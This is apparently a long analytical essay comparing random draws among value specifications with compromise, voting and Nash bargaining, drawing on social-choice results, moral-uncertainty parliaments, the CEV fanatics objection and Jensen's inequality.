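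Random serial dictatorship can still produce wasteful lotteries. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with four voters and four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The rule selects *a* and *b* with probability 5/12 each and *c* and *d* with probability 1/12 each. All four voters would be better off with a coin flip between *a* and *b*, for any utilities consistent with their rankings. When voters may rank options as tied and there are at least four voters and four options, every extension of random dictatorship that treats all voters equally and all options equally either allows this kind of waste or sometimes lets a voter gain by lying.

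Another variation gives every theory a random positive weight and maximises the weighted sum of their scores, instead of drawing a single theory. This rules out any option that is worse than another on some theory and better on none, and it sometimes lets a shared second choice win. Suppose the first stakeholder's weight is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the second's is the remainder. At *c* = 0.6, C wins whenever the first weight falls between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens a fifth of the time. At *c* = 0.4, it never wins. But because this variation adds up scores across theories, it needs the common scale that the sortition model was meant to avoid.

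### The shared second choice

A draw among favourites cannot select an option that is nobody's favourite, however good it is for everyone. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, and all of them rank the remaining option second. The draw gives each voter a 0.1% chance of getting their favourite and a 99.9% chance of getting something they rank below their shared second choice.

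Gibbard showed that, when there are at least three options, every strategy-proof rule sometimes selects a lottery when everyone would prefer another one, unless the rule is a dictatorship in which one person always gets their way. Suppose we draw one ballot at random, with a probability of 0.3 that it is a particular voter's and 0.7 that it belongs to one of the others, who all share a different favourite. Each side's favourite is worth 1 to itself and 0 to the other side. Everyone has the same second choice, worth 0.4 to the first voter and 0.8 to each of the others. The draw is worth only 0.3 to the first voter and 0.7 to each of the others, so everyone would rather have the second choice for certain. We can construct a case like this for any probabilities, as long as more than one person has a chance of deciding.

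A rule might do better than drawing one specification at random if it only has to prevent some voters from gaining by lying. One of Lederer's rules selects an option for certain if a majority ranks it first, and otherwise draws with equal chances from all the options that at least one voter ranks first. With three options, nobody gains by lying as long as everyone's second choice is worth at most half as much as their favourite, on a scale where their worst option is worth 0. But if voters may be almost indifferent between their top two options, a strategy-proof rule that never selects a unanimously worse option cannot guarantee much more than a 60% chance to an option that 60% of voters rank first, which is close to what drawing one specification at random gives. Strategy-proof rules can therefore be more decisive than the random draw when second choices are poor, but not when second choices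 are excellent and a compromise would do the most good.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested how other voting methods handle a shared second choice. In their double trolley problem, an agent moves around a small grid while a trolley rolls towards X people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch that sends the trolley towards two other people, or push a large man onto the track, which harms him but stops the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman score the options as follows.

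| | Push the man | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Pushing the man is best under utilitarianism and doing nothing is best under deontology, so choosing one of the theories at random would never lead to flipping the switch. When X is large, however, flipping the switch is almost as good as pushing the man under utilitarianism, and far better under deontology.

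In *Nash voting*, a separate neural network represents each theory and has a budget of votes to spend for or against each action. The program weights each network's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The networks learn by competing with each other. Apart from small artefacts, the trained agents only pushed the man or did nothing. Each network learned to spend its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence completely determined the outcome. This is worse for minority theories than a random draw, since a theory with a credence of 49% gets nothing. When the networks were trained without knowing which theory they were competing against, the agent occasionally flipped the switch, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the cause.

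*Variance voting* rules out tactical voting because the program takes each theory's scores directly. It rescales them so that every theory's scores have the same variance, then adds them up weighted by credence. For this one decision with X = 10, utilitarianism's rescaled scores are about 0.83 for pushing, 0.58 for switching and −1.41 for doing nothing, while deontology's are about −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98. Switching wins easily with equal credences, and it wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%. With X = 3, that range narrows to between about 32% and 59%. The trained agents likewise flipped the switch when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X rose.

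The experiment is an illustration with made-up scores and one training run per variant, so we can't use it to estimate how often compromises like this exist. Variance voting finds one here because the program can read each theory's scores directly, so nobody can lie about them. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that people's genuine preferences are hard to elicit. If human stakeholders supplied the scores, they would have the same reason to exaggerate as councillor 1. By Hylland's theorem, no method of combining their reports can remove that incentive without becoming a random draw.

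Another weakness of variance voting is that adding an option no theory ranks first can change the outcome, which can't happen with a random draw. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories rated very low to a simpler trolley problem, the agent diverted the trolley less often, although it never took the new action. The new action greatly increased the spread of utilitarianism's scores, so rescaling them shrank its preference between the other two actions.

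Their appendix on random voting gives a more extreme example of a shared second choice. One theory scores three actions 0, 99 and 100, and the other scores them 100, 99 and 0. A fair draw between the theories has an expected score of 50 under each, and it can never select the action that both score at 99. Stakeholders who foresee this could agree on that action before the draw, but then bargaining has produced the compromise. If the decision-maker draws without giving them that chance, each loses, in expectation, almost half of what they could have had.

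### One draw or many

Drawing one specification for a whole series of decisions can have the same expected payoffs as drawing a new one for each decision, but very different risks. The table compares the two methods over 100 equally important decisions that don't affect one another. A stakeholder scores 1 for each decision that goes their way and 0 for each that doesn't.

| | One draw for all 100 | A separate draw for each |
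|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff with a weight of 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 50 | 5 |
| Chance of getting nothing with a weight of 50% | 50% | practically zero |
| Chance of winning at least once with a weight of 1% | 1% | 63% |

For ordinary decisions, separate draws look clearly better. They spread the wins more evenly and protect small minorities over time, whereas a single draw gives those minorities only a chance of protection.

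The last row shows how a rule can be proportional in each decision but grossly disproportionate in its final result. A stakeholder with a weight of 1% wins at least one of 100 separate draws with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. This is fair if they want a say in next year's holiday, because they win about one decision in a hundred. But if they want to do something irreversible, one win is enough, so their influence over the outcome is 63% instead of 1%. A stakeholder with the other 99% who wants to keep something intact must win all 100 draws, and the probability of that is only 37%.

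Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate this point with a button that permanently shuts down the internet. Pressing it is abhorrent under theories with a combined credence of 99.9%, but desirable under a theory with the remaining 0.1%, perhaps one on which all technology is bad. If the agent draws a theory only once, the probability that it presses the button is 0.1%. If it draws at every step, the probability exceeds 60% after 1,000 steps and approaches certainty with more steps.

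They consider drawing a whole policy once, before the agent goes into use, but doubt this would work in practice. Many teams may deploy agents, and each deployment would involve its own draw. Designers also revise their credences, and each revision would seem to call for a new draw. Keeping the first draw would avoid redrawing but would mean ignoring everything learned since.

Separate draws can waste effort even where nothing is irreversible. In the discussion of the sortition model, a commenter describes two envelopes, one containing $10 and the other fake money. You pay $1 to choose one and then get 100 opportunities to pay $1 to swap. If your credences are 55% and 45% and you draw at every opportunity, you will swap just under half the time and spend about $50 to pursue $10. Keeping either envelope would be better. Another commenter replies that the comparison with a fixed prize fails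 because moral stakes vary from one decision to the next. That objection holds for many decisions, but not for long projects. A city that draws its transport policy at random every month may end up with half a tramway and half a motorway, which is worse by everyone's standards than finishing either one.

### Barring extreme specifications

Supporters of the draw can reply that the organisers could exclude some options, including the button, before anyone votes. The draw would still be strategy-proof, meaning that nobody could gain by voting dishonestly, as long as the exclusions did not depend on the ballots. This is because Gibbard's theorem takes the set of options as given. A stakeholder who wanted the button would name their favourite among the remaining options.

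Stakeholders can gain by lying if their own reports determine which options are excluded. Suppose ten people choose among three options, and the organisers strike out any option that at least nine of them rank last. One person's favourite is B, with A second. Eight others honestly rank B last. The tenth prefers A to B and B to C, but if he pretends to rank B last, the organisers strike it out and its supporter's 10% chance passes to A. This works even if B is not dangerous. Lederer cites a result of Jean-Pierre Benoît which implies that every strategy-proof rule, meaning one under which nobody can gain by lying, leaves some chance of selecting an option that all but one voter rank last.

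Someone therefore has to decide, without relying on the ballots, which values are too extreme to include in the draw, and a group that disagrees about values may disagree about that too. A majority with this power could declare a minority's harmless wishes extreme and shut it out permanently, which the draw was supposed to prevent. Giving everyone a veto would protect minorities, but with hundreds of theories or stakeholders, any one of them could block everything except its own favourite.

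The organisers could more easily defend a narrower exclusion, which leaves every value specification in the draw and excludes only actions that would make later draws pointless, whoever wants them. This would rule out both the internet button and a majority's plan to abolish the draw. It also follows from proportional say, since a stakeholder with 1% of the weight is not entitled to make the other 99% of decisions. But the organisers still have to recognise such actions in advance, and every team that deploys an agent has to exclude them. The exclusion also helps little when every option is irreversible, as when a group must decide whether to save a species that will otherwise die out.

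## Bargaining with the random draw as the fallback

Organisers who plan a random draw can first give the stakeholders time to agree on something else, and hold the draw only if the talks fail. In the example with options A, B and C, both stakeholders would agree to C at *c* = 0.6, while at *c* = 0.4 the draw would go ahead. Nobody has to compare one person's utilities with another's, because each stakeholder only compares C with their own prospects in the draw.

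### A parliament that expects a lottery

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) sketches a procedure of this kind for a person unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and does what the parliament decides. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) adds a voting rule called *proportional chances voting*.

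1. In a parliament of 100, a theory with a credence of 40% gets 40 delegates.
2. Before each vote the delegates negotiate. They may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.
3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

If the delegates skipped the second step and voted for their favourites, this would be a random dictatorship. Negotiation matters because every vote carries some probability. Suppose 90 delegates want A and ten want B. The 90 could ignore the ten under majority rule, but under proportional chances the ten can give B a 10% chance, and the 90 will concede something to remove that chance. They will concede little, however. If each side values its favourite at 1 and the other side's at 0, the 90 expect 0.9 from the vote, so they will accept only a compromise worth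 more than that to them.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in one that forbids pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, linguine with clams next, and lentil curry least. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But the curry is the worst of the three meals for the 40% of delegates who represent the human-welfare view, so any lottery over the meals is at least as good for them. They have no reason to give up the pie for the curry unless the other delegates offer them votes on another motion.

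Such trades require the parliament to consider many decisions together, and Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this creates a dilemma. If the parliament makes decisions one at a time, it may make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. If it makes all of life's decisions at once, nobody can work out what it would choose.

### Whether anyone rolls the dice

In both versions of the parliament, the delegates negotiate and vote as if the lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. Kira therefore never has to act on an option that only one delegate supported. Because the delegates are imaginary, she can stipulate that they don't know the lottery won't happen.

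The trick has a drawback when the delegates find no compromise. With 51 delegates for A, 49 for B and *c* = 0.4, both sides vote for their favourites and A wins for certain. A real draw would have given B a 49% chance. Kira's dinner shows the same weakness. If no one makes a deal, the result depends on the 20 delegates who only want to avoid pork. If they vote for the linguine, it wins with 50 votes. If they vote for the curry, the pie wins with 40, although Kira has 60% credence that eating it is wrong.

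Newberry and Ord concede that real stakeholders would also see through the trick, so a real committee has to be willing to carry out the random draw. *Some chance for consensus* gives a simple rule for this. Each voter fills in a consensus ballot and a fallback ballot. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn fallback ballot decides.

In the earlier example, six voters support A and four support B. If all ten value C at 0.9 and write it on their consensus ballots, C wins, and nobody gains by forcing the draw instead. But if one of A's supporters values C at only 0.5, she prefers the draw, which is worth 0.6 to her. She can force it with her ballot alone, and the other nine then lose a good compromise.

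MaxParC, the later method of Heitzig and Simmons, does not require unanimity, so a lone objector has less power. If the other nine move their shares of the probability to C, it has a 90% chance of winning, and the objector's 10% stays with A. Under both rules, voters can still sometimes gain by misstating their preferences, as Gibbard's theorem implies. For example, when two compromises are available, a voter may pretend to reject the one she likes less to get the other.

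### The Nash bargaining solution

Stakeholders often have several agreements to choose from, all better for everyone than the fallback. Nash's rule of picking the largest product of gains then decides between them. Economists call it the *Nash bargaining solution*, and its general form is

$$\max_x \; \prod_i \big(u_i(x) - d_i\big)^{a_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is stakeholder $i$'s fallback and $a_i$ is their weight. The agreement $x$ can be an option or a lottery but must leave nobody below their fallback. If the weights are equal, we can ignore the exponents. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves justifies the formula by arguing that several sensible-looking bargaining procedures lead rational negotiators to this solution and that several sets of attractive axioms imply it.

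With a fair draw as the fallback, $d_i$ is 0.5 for both stakeholders. At *c* = 0.6, C gives each a gain of 0.1, for a product of 0.01. Mixing in A makes the product smaller. For example, a lottery with a 90% chance of C and a 10% chance of A is worth 0.64 to one stakeholder and 0.54 to the other, so the product of the gains is 0.14 × 0.04 = 0.0056. The solution is therefore C for certain. At *c* = 0.4, no option or lottery has payoffs that add up to more than 1, so none can give both stakeholders more than 0.5, and the solution is to keep the draw.

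Some versions of a parliament can select compromises that no weighted sum would select, such as C at *c* = 0.4, and Newberry and Ord count this as an advantage of parliaments. Their own version would not do so if the delegates maximise expected utility, because both sides would rather take their chances in the vote.

The difference between a bargain and a blended objective is easier to see when the weights are unequal. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and *c* = 0.6.

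| Method | Stakeholder 1 expects | Stakeholder 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the weighted sum (A for certain) | 1 | 0 |
| Draw with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Nash bargain from that draw (A 42.5%, C 57.5%) | 0.77 | 0.345 |

Stakeholder 1 won't accept a guaranteed C, because the draw is worth more to her, but both stakeholders gain from a lottery between A and C. So an agreement may still involve a random choice. Stakeholder 2 gets slightly more from bargaining than from the draw, and nothing from the blended objective.

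The units of utility do not affect which agreement wins, because multiplying all of stakeholder 2's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten. The choice of fallback, however, can change the result a great deal. Suppose stakeholder 1 already controls the decision, so that failed talks would leave the two with 0.8 and 0. With equal weights and *c* = 0.6, the Nash bargain is a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C, worth 0.9 and 0.15. With a fair draw as the fallback, the same formula gives both stakeholders 0.6. Using the draw therefore removes whatever advantage the stronger party had. That is a good reason to choose it on grounds of fairness, but it also gives the stronger party a reason to refuse to take part.

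### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves applies the formula to moral theories, with credences as the weights and a draw with those same probabilities as the fallback. Suppose someone has a credence of 90% that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than not eating it, and 10% that it is seriously wrong. If she maximised expected choice-worthiness, she would probably give up meat, because so much is at stake if the second view is right. Under the Nash solution, she would eat meat with a probability of 90%. When there are only two options and two theories that disagree about them, any change from the draw that is better according to one theory is worse according to the other, so the solution is always the draw itself.

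When a person faces several decisions, each moral theory can concede the ones that matter less by its own standards. Greaves considers a person divided equally between utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also donate either to reducing risks to humanity's survival or to needy people nearby. The table lists the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

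| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce risks to humanity | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Donate locally | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

A draw between the theories is worth 0 to each. The Nash solution is to let the two die and donate to reduce the risks, which is worth 9 to each theory. Utilitarianism loses 1 point on the killing, and common sense loses 1 point on the donation. The bargain takes account of how much a decision matters to a theory compared with that theory's other concerns, so its advice depends on which decisions the person bundles together. The recommendation about meat could also change if she considered it alongside other decisions.

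The method also breaks down if she has any credence in a theory on which every outcome is equally good. No option is better than the random draw under that theory, so every product is zero and the formula cannot rank the options. Theories differ in this way from real negotiators, who would stay out of a negotiation if they were indifferent to its outcome.

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, found that bargaining is somewhat less prone than maximising expected choice-worthiness to letting a very unlikely theory dictate decisions because the stakes are enormous under that theory. They still tentatively concluded that maximising expected choice-worthiness was better overall. In the journal version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) left open whether bargaining is better than a version of expected choice-worthiness that sets the theories'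 scales by their structure.

### What people judge to be the best compromise

Moore and colleagues tested whether people share the intuition behind the product. They asked US adults, recruited online, to imagine that a local health department was considering three proposals affecting three equal-sized groups. For example, one proposal reduced the cost of a medical visit by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the others, while another reduced it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times or years of life.

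Participants chose the "best compromise" from each set of three proposals. They were split into four conditions of 102 people, which differed in the charts they saw. The area chart showed the sum as an area, and the volume chart showed the product as the volume of a box. The table covers the scenarios in which the two formulas favoured different proposals, with 216 answers per condition.

| Charts | Chose the proposal with the largest product | Chose the proposal with the largest sum |
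|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

Guessing would have put each figure at 33%. The preference for the product was strongest among people who saw only the chart of the sum, so the charts probably did not cause it. People who saw no chart seem to have found the task hard, since only 42% of them chose the proposal when both formulas favoured the same one, compared with 64% to 76% of those who saw charts.

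The participants may have disliked proposals that left one group with almost nothing. But they also preferred the product to a rule based only on the worst-off group and to a sum with a penalty for inequality. The wording may have mattered too, since a person can call a proposal the best compromise and still think a different one should be adopted. Moore and colleagues found that the formulas conflicted in 15% of cases in a large data set of everyday moral dilemmas, but in only 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

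These results support the product when the alternative to agreement is roughly nothing, but not when it is a random draw. Suppose the two proposals about medical costs were the only ones. A draw among the groups' favourites would select the equal proposal with probability one third and the unequal one with probability two thirds. The first group would expect about $18 and each of the others about $84. Neither proposal gives every group more than it expects from the draw, so the talks would fail, and the draw would leave the first group with $1 two times out of three. Stakeholders who want the equal compromise that most participants chose need a different fallback.

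### Stakeholders who want others harmed

In the examples so far, stakeholders who lost the draw only missed out. Losing can be worse than that if the winner would use their turn to hurt the others.

This objection arose over *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to have an AI act on the values people would hold after reflection. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky uses Bostrom's parliament to explain how a minority with strong feelings, such as people who want to protect animals, could get its way.

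In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) imagines a population with a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. The delegates act as if a lottery over their votes will decide the outcome, so the fanatics' votes carry a small chance of that punishment. The heretics' delegates can remove that chance only by offering the fanatics something they prefer to it, such as the certainty of a lesser punishment. The lesser punishment can still be dreadful, as long as the AI could devise something far worse.

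In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. The others value the future they want at 1, getting nothing at 0 and the hell at −100. The draw is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them, so they would be better off giving the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to create the hell. If the worst thing the 1% wanted had a value of −10, the draw would be worth 0.89 to the others, and they would give up at most 11% of the future to avoid it. A stakeholder's bargaining power thus grows with the harm they want to do, even if no one bluffs.

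These figures are the most that the 1% could extract. Their share in a Nash bargain depends on what else they value. Suppose everyone values resources in proportion to their amount, and the 1% would like having all the world's resources as much as they would like the hell. They would then trade their 1% chance of the hell for anything over 1% of the resources, and the formula, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, would give them 2%. If all the resources were worth only a fiftieth as much to them as the hell, they would refuse anything less than half, and the formula would give them just over half. People who want to hurt others and care about little else, such as Cederborg's fanatics, have the most leverage.

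A reader of Cederborg's post added that a single sadist in a group of five could cause a smaller version of the problem, even without an AI. The problem matters much less in bargaining between moral theories. Cederborg (2025) observes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that a person seldom gives credence to a theory that favors making outcomes worse by the standards of the other theories she finds plausible, whereas among billions of people some are certain to want to hurt others.

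### Changing the fallback or the preferences that count

One repair is to let the delegates vote only for actions that make nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that when an AI acts for billions of people, every action, including doing nothing, makes someone worse off, so the delegates would have nothing to vote on. Removing the lottery would take away the fanatics' leverage, but a united majority of 51% could then do whatever it liked to the other 49%.

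Cederborg's own suggestion keeps the draw but restricts which preferences count. The AI would ignore a preference about a person, whom he calls Steve, unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of its being counted. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve would then not count, so they would have nothing to trade. But the rule could protect Steve too much. If he cheats his customers, the AI would also ignore their wish to see him fined, since it does not serve his well-being and he would not approve of its being counted. A workable version would have to distinguish the customers' wish from the fanatics', and people who disagree about values will disagree about how.

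Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, proposes replacing the random draw with a fallback in which everyone dies. She assumes that people who fail to agree on a safe AI will end up with one that kills them. The fanatics then have no chance of taking charge, and they die too if they refuse to agree. This guarantees each person only an outcome no worse than death, so the Nash solution might still treat someone terribly if millions of people hate them.

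Kosoy therefore adds a preliminary round of bargaining in which nobody can press for harm to anyone else. Let $x_i$ be everything that person $i$ experiences, $x_{-i}$ what all the others experience, and $y$ everything that nobody observes directly. The preliminary round replaces each utility function with

$$\tilde u_i(x_i, x_{-i}, y) = \max_{x'} \, u_i(x_i, x', y)$$

which scores an outcome as if everyone else's experiences were exactly what person $i$ would like them to be. For example, a fanatic gets 1 from his own comfort and 2 from his neighbour's suffering. His modified function always includes the 2, whatever happens to the neighbour, so he can gain only by bargaining for his own comfort. If the neighbour also gets 1 from her comfort, they agree that both should be comfortable. By their true utilities this outcome is worth 1 to each, and it becomes the fallback for a second round,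 in which they bargain with their true preferences. The neighbour won't accept less than 1, so the fanatic cannot make her suffer. They can still make other deals in the second round, such as each giving up a habit that the other detests.

The preliminary round fails against a fanatic who wants to feel everything an exact copy of his neighbour feels as it suffers. That suffering is part of his own experience, so the modified function doesn't remove it, and the first bargain may include it in the fallback. Kosoy hopes to find a version that disregards any wish about running other people's minds, but has not worked one out.

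Stakeholders can also gain by lying about which outcomes they consider worse than death. Such a lie rules out agreements that the stakeholder would have accepted but likes less than others. If enough people lie this way, no agreement may be left. Under Kosoy's proposal everyone then dies, whereas a random draw would still give someone their favourite outcome.

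## How the shape of payoffs decides between compromise and a draw

Two stakeholders prefer option C to a fair draw when *c* is above 0.5, and prefer the draw when it is below. In a real dispute, *c* depends on how fast each person's utility falls as the outcome moves away from what they want. A person who barely minds small departures loses little by meeting halfway. But if even a small departure ruins the outcome for them, halfway is almost as bad as losing, and they would rather flip a coin.

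### Jensen's inequality

The result that makes this precise bears the name of the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. Take a function $f$ and two points $a < b$, and let a lottery yield $b$ with probability $q$ and $a$ otherwise. The average point is $m = (1-q)a + qb$. If $f$ is concave, then

$$f(m) \ge (1-q)\,f(a) + q\,f(b)$$

If $f$ is convex, the inequality points the other way, and if $f$ is a straight line, the two sides are equal.

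The proof compares slopes. As we move from left to right, the slope of a concave function never increases, so its average slope from $a$ to $m$ is at least its average slope from $m$ to $b$:

$$\frac{f(m)-f(a)}{m-a} \ge \frac{f(b)-f(m)}{b-m}$$

Since $m$ lies a fraction $q$ of the way from $a$ to $b$, the first denominator is $q(b-a)$ and the second is $(1-q)(b-a)$. Multiplying both sides by $q(1-q)(b-a)$ gives

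$$(1-q)\,\big(f(m)-f(a)\big) \ge q\,\big(f(b)-f(m)\big)$$

and collecting the $f(m)$ terms on the left gives the inequality.

Let $f$ be a person's utility, and let $a$ and $b$ be the two outcomes that a draw might select. The left side is the utility of the averaged outcome, and the right side is the expected utility of the draw. If $f$ is concave between $a$ and $b$, the person likes the averaged outcome at least as much as the draw, and if $f$ is convex there, the person likes the draw at least as much.

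### A policy between two ideals

Let a policy *x* take any value from 0 to 1. Stakeholder 1 wants 0 and stakeholder 2 wants 1, and each has a utility of 1 minus the distance from their ideal, raised to a power *p*:

$$u_1(x) = 1 - x^p \qquad u_2(x) = 1 - (1-x)^p$$

A policy one tenth of the way from a person's ideal gives them a loss of 0.01 when *p* = 2 and 0.32 when *p* = 0.5.

A fair draw between 0 and 1 gives each stakeholder an expected utility of 0.5 for every *p*, because it always picks one of the two ends. The midpoint gives each of them $1 - 0.5^p$, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when *p* is greater than 1.

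| *p* | Each gets at the midpoint | Each expects from a fair draw | Policy with the largest sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | All tie |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

The last column matters for the choice between merging and drawing. With *p* = 0.5, the sum of the utilities is $2 - \sqrt{x} - \sqrt{1-x}$, which is 0.59 at the midpoint and 1 at either end. No policy does better than 1, because the square of $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{1-x}$ is $1 + 2\sqrt{x(1-x)}$, which is never below 1. A decision-maker who maximises the sum will therefore pick one of the extremes and get the same total as the draw. When payoffs are convex, Jensen's inequality is an argument against averaging outcomes, but not against maximising a blended objective. Maximising that objective already leads away from the midpoint, and no draw can score higher on it than the best single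 outcome.

When weights are unequal, the averaged outcome can differ from the outcome that maximizes the blended objective, even if payoffs are concave. Suppose stakeholder 1 has a weight of 0.7 and stakeholder 2 has a weight of 0.3. If the draw uses these weights as probabilities, their expected payoffs from it are 0.7 and 0.3. The weighted average of their ideals is *x* = 0.3. In the table, each pair of payoffs lists stakeholder 1 first.

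| *p* | Payoffs at the averaged outcome | Policy that maximises the weighted sum | Payoffs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 and 0.51 | 0.3 | 0.91 and 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 and 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.94 and 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

For every *p* above 1, both stakeholders prefer the averaged outcome to the draw, as Jensen's inequality implies. But the averaged outcome maximises the weighted sum only when *p* = 2. As payoffs become closer to linear, the maximiser moves towards the ideal of the stakeholder with more weight, and below a *p* of about 1.6 stakeholder 2 would prefer the draw. So a minority that agrees to a blended objective just because everyone's payoffs are concave may end up with less than it would expect from a lottery.

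### How far each specification is satisfied

In many disputes, the stakeholders' positions don't lie along a single line. It may be more natural to measure an option by the share of each stakeholder's wish list it delivers, from 0 to 1. Option A delivers everything to stakeholder 1 and nothing to stakeholder 2, B does the reverse, and C delivers the same share *s* to both. The utility of C, *c*, now depends on *s*, and the shape of that dependence strongly affects the threshold.

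| Utility of a share *s* | C beats a fair draw if *s* exceeds | *c* when *s* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{s}$ | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| $s$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $s^2$ | 0.71 | 0.16 |

A square-root payoff fits a stakeholder whose list starts with a few essentials, so the first quarter of the list brings half the benefit. A squared payoff fits a stakeholder who wants the complete set and gets little from part of it. A compromise that delivers 40% of each list is better than the draw for two stakeholders of the first kind and much worse for two of the second.

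These curves apply only to *s*. Applying one to *c* counts a stakeholder's caution twice, because *c* already includes it. Suppose a stakeholder says that C is as good to her as a 40% chance of her favourite, so *c* is 0.4. An adviser who takes the square root of *c* "to allow for risk aversion" gets 0.63 and recommends C over a fair draw, even though her answer implies that she prefers the draw's 50% chance of her favourite.

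Nor can the adviser take the curve from some other kind of decision. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, used people's answers to hypothetical choices to estimate how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. They found that it depends on whether the choice is about risk, about spreading consumption over time, or about giving to others. A curve fitted to someone's savings plan, then, doesn't reveal what they would accept in place of a draw. (A planner's own dislike of risk or inequality is a separate matter, which bears on fairness.)

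### More stakeholders and a lower threshold

In an equal draw among *n* stakeholders, each has a 1/*n* chance of getting their favourite. If their favourite has a utility of 1 and everyone else's has a utility of 0, they will prefer any option with a utility above 1/*n* to the draw. With 100 stakeholders, the threshold is 0.01. An option reaches it when *s* is 1% of each wish list if utility is linear in *s*, 0.01% if utility is the square root of *s*, and 10% if utility is the square of *s*.

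The threshold falls as the group grows, but the available compromises may get worse just as fast. If 100 people split a fixed budget equally, each gets 1% of it. With linear utility, that share is worth 0.01, the same as the draw, and the tie holds for any number of people. With square-root utility, the share is worth 0.1, ten times as much as the draw, and with squared utility it is worth a hundredth as much as the draw. When the only compromise is to divide a fixed resource, adding people can widen the relative gap between splitting and drawing, but it doesn't change which is better.

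A compromise can be far better than a draw when there is something everyone can enjoy at once. *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, gives an extreme case. Each person most wants to spend resources on simulations of themselves and places almost no value on simulations of anyone else. Everyone also values a shared good, "consensium", a thousandth as much as their own simulations. If a million people put everything into consensium, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have bought alone, and is a thousand times better off than if everyone had spent only on themselves. A draw in which the winner spends everything on their own simulations is no better in expectation than spending separately, so consensium beats the draw by the same factor. Two people would do better to ignore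 consensium, because it would have to be worth at least half as much to them as their own simulations to justify buying it.

Whether real disputes contain anything like consensium is an empirical question, and there are reasons to expect the threshold to stay well above 1/*n*. People often get something out of each other's favourites. If the average favourite of someone else is worth *v* to a stakeholder, the draw is worth

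$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) v$$

to them. With *v* = 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.65 for two people to about 0.31 for 100, and never goes below 0.3. Stakeholders also come in blocs. Someone whose bloc makes up 60% of the group has a 60% chance in the draw, whether the group has ten members or ten million.

In a larger group, more people also have to find the compromise good enough, which is a problem even when their standards are low. If each person independently has a 99% chance of finding a given option good enough, the chance that everyone does is 37% in a group of 100 and about 0.004% in a group of 1,000. For large groups, the sensible comparison is therefore with rules such as MaxParC, under which a few objectors cannot block a compromise that nearly everyone likes.

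### When halfway is worthless

Jensen's inequality compares a lottery with the outcome at its average, so it applies only when that outcome exists. Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, and there is no average of the two for them to choose, however cautious they are. Sometimes a middle option exists but is worse for both sides than losing. If a country that drives on the left merges with one that drives on the right, each would prefer the other's rule to a law that lets every driver choose.

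A stakeholder with all-or-nothing values has a utility of 1 if they get at least a share *t* of a budget, and 0 if they get less. This payoff is neither concave nor convex, and whether a split or a draw is better depends on *t*. If two stakeholders each need 40%, an even split satisfies both and no draw can do better. If each needs 60%, an even split gives both a utility of 0, while a fair draw gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The agents from an earlier example who want 90% of the universe for paperclips or for staples are in the second situation.

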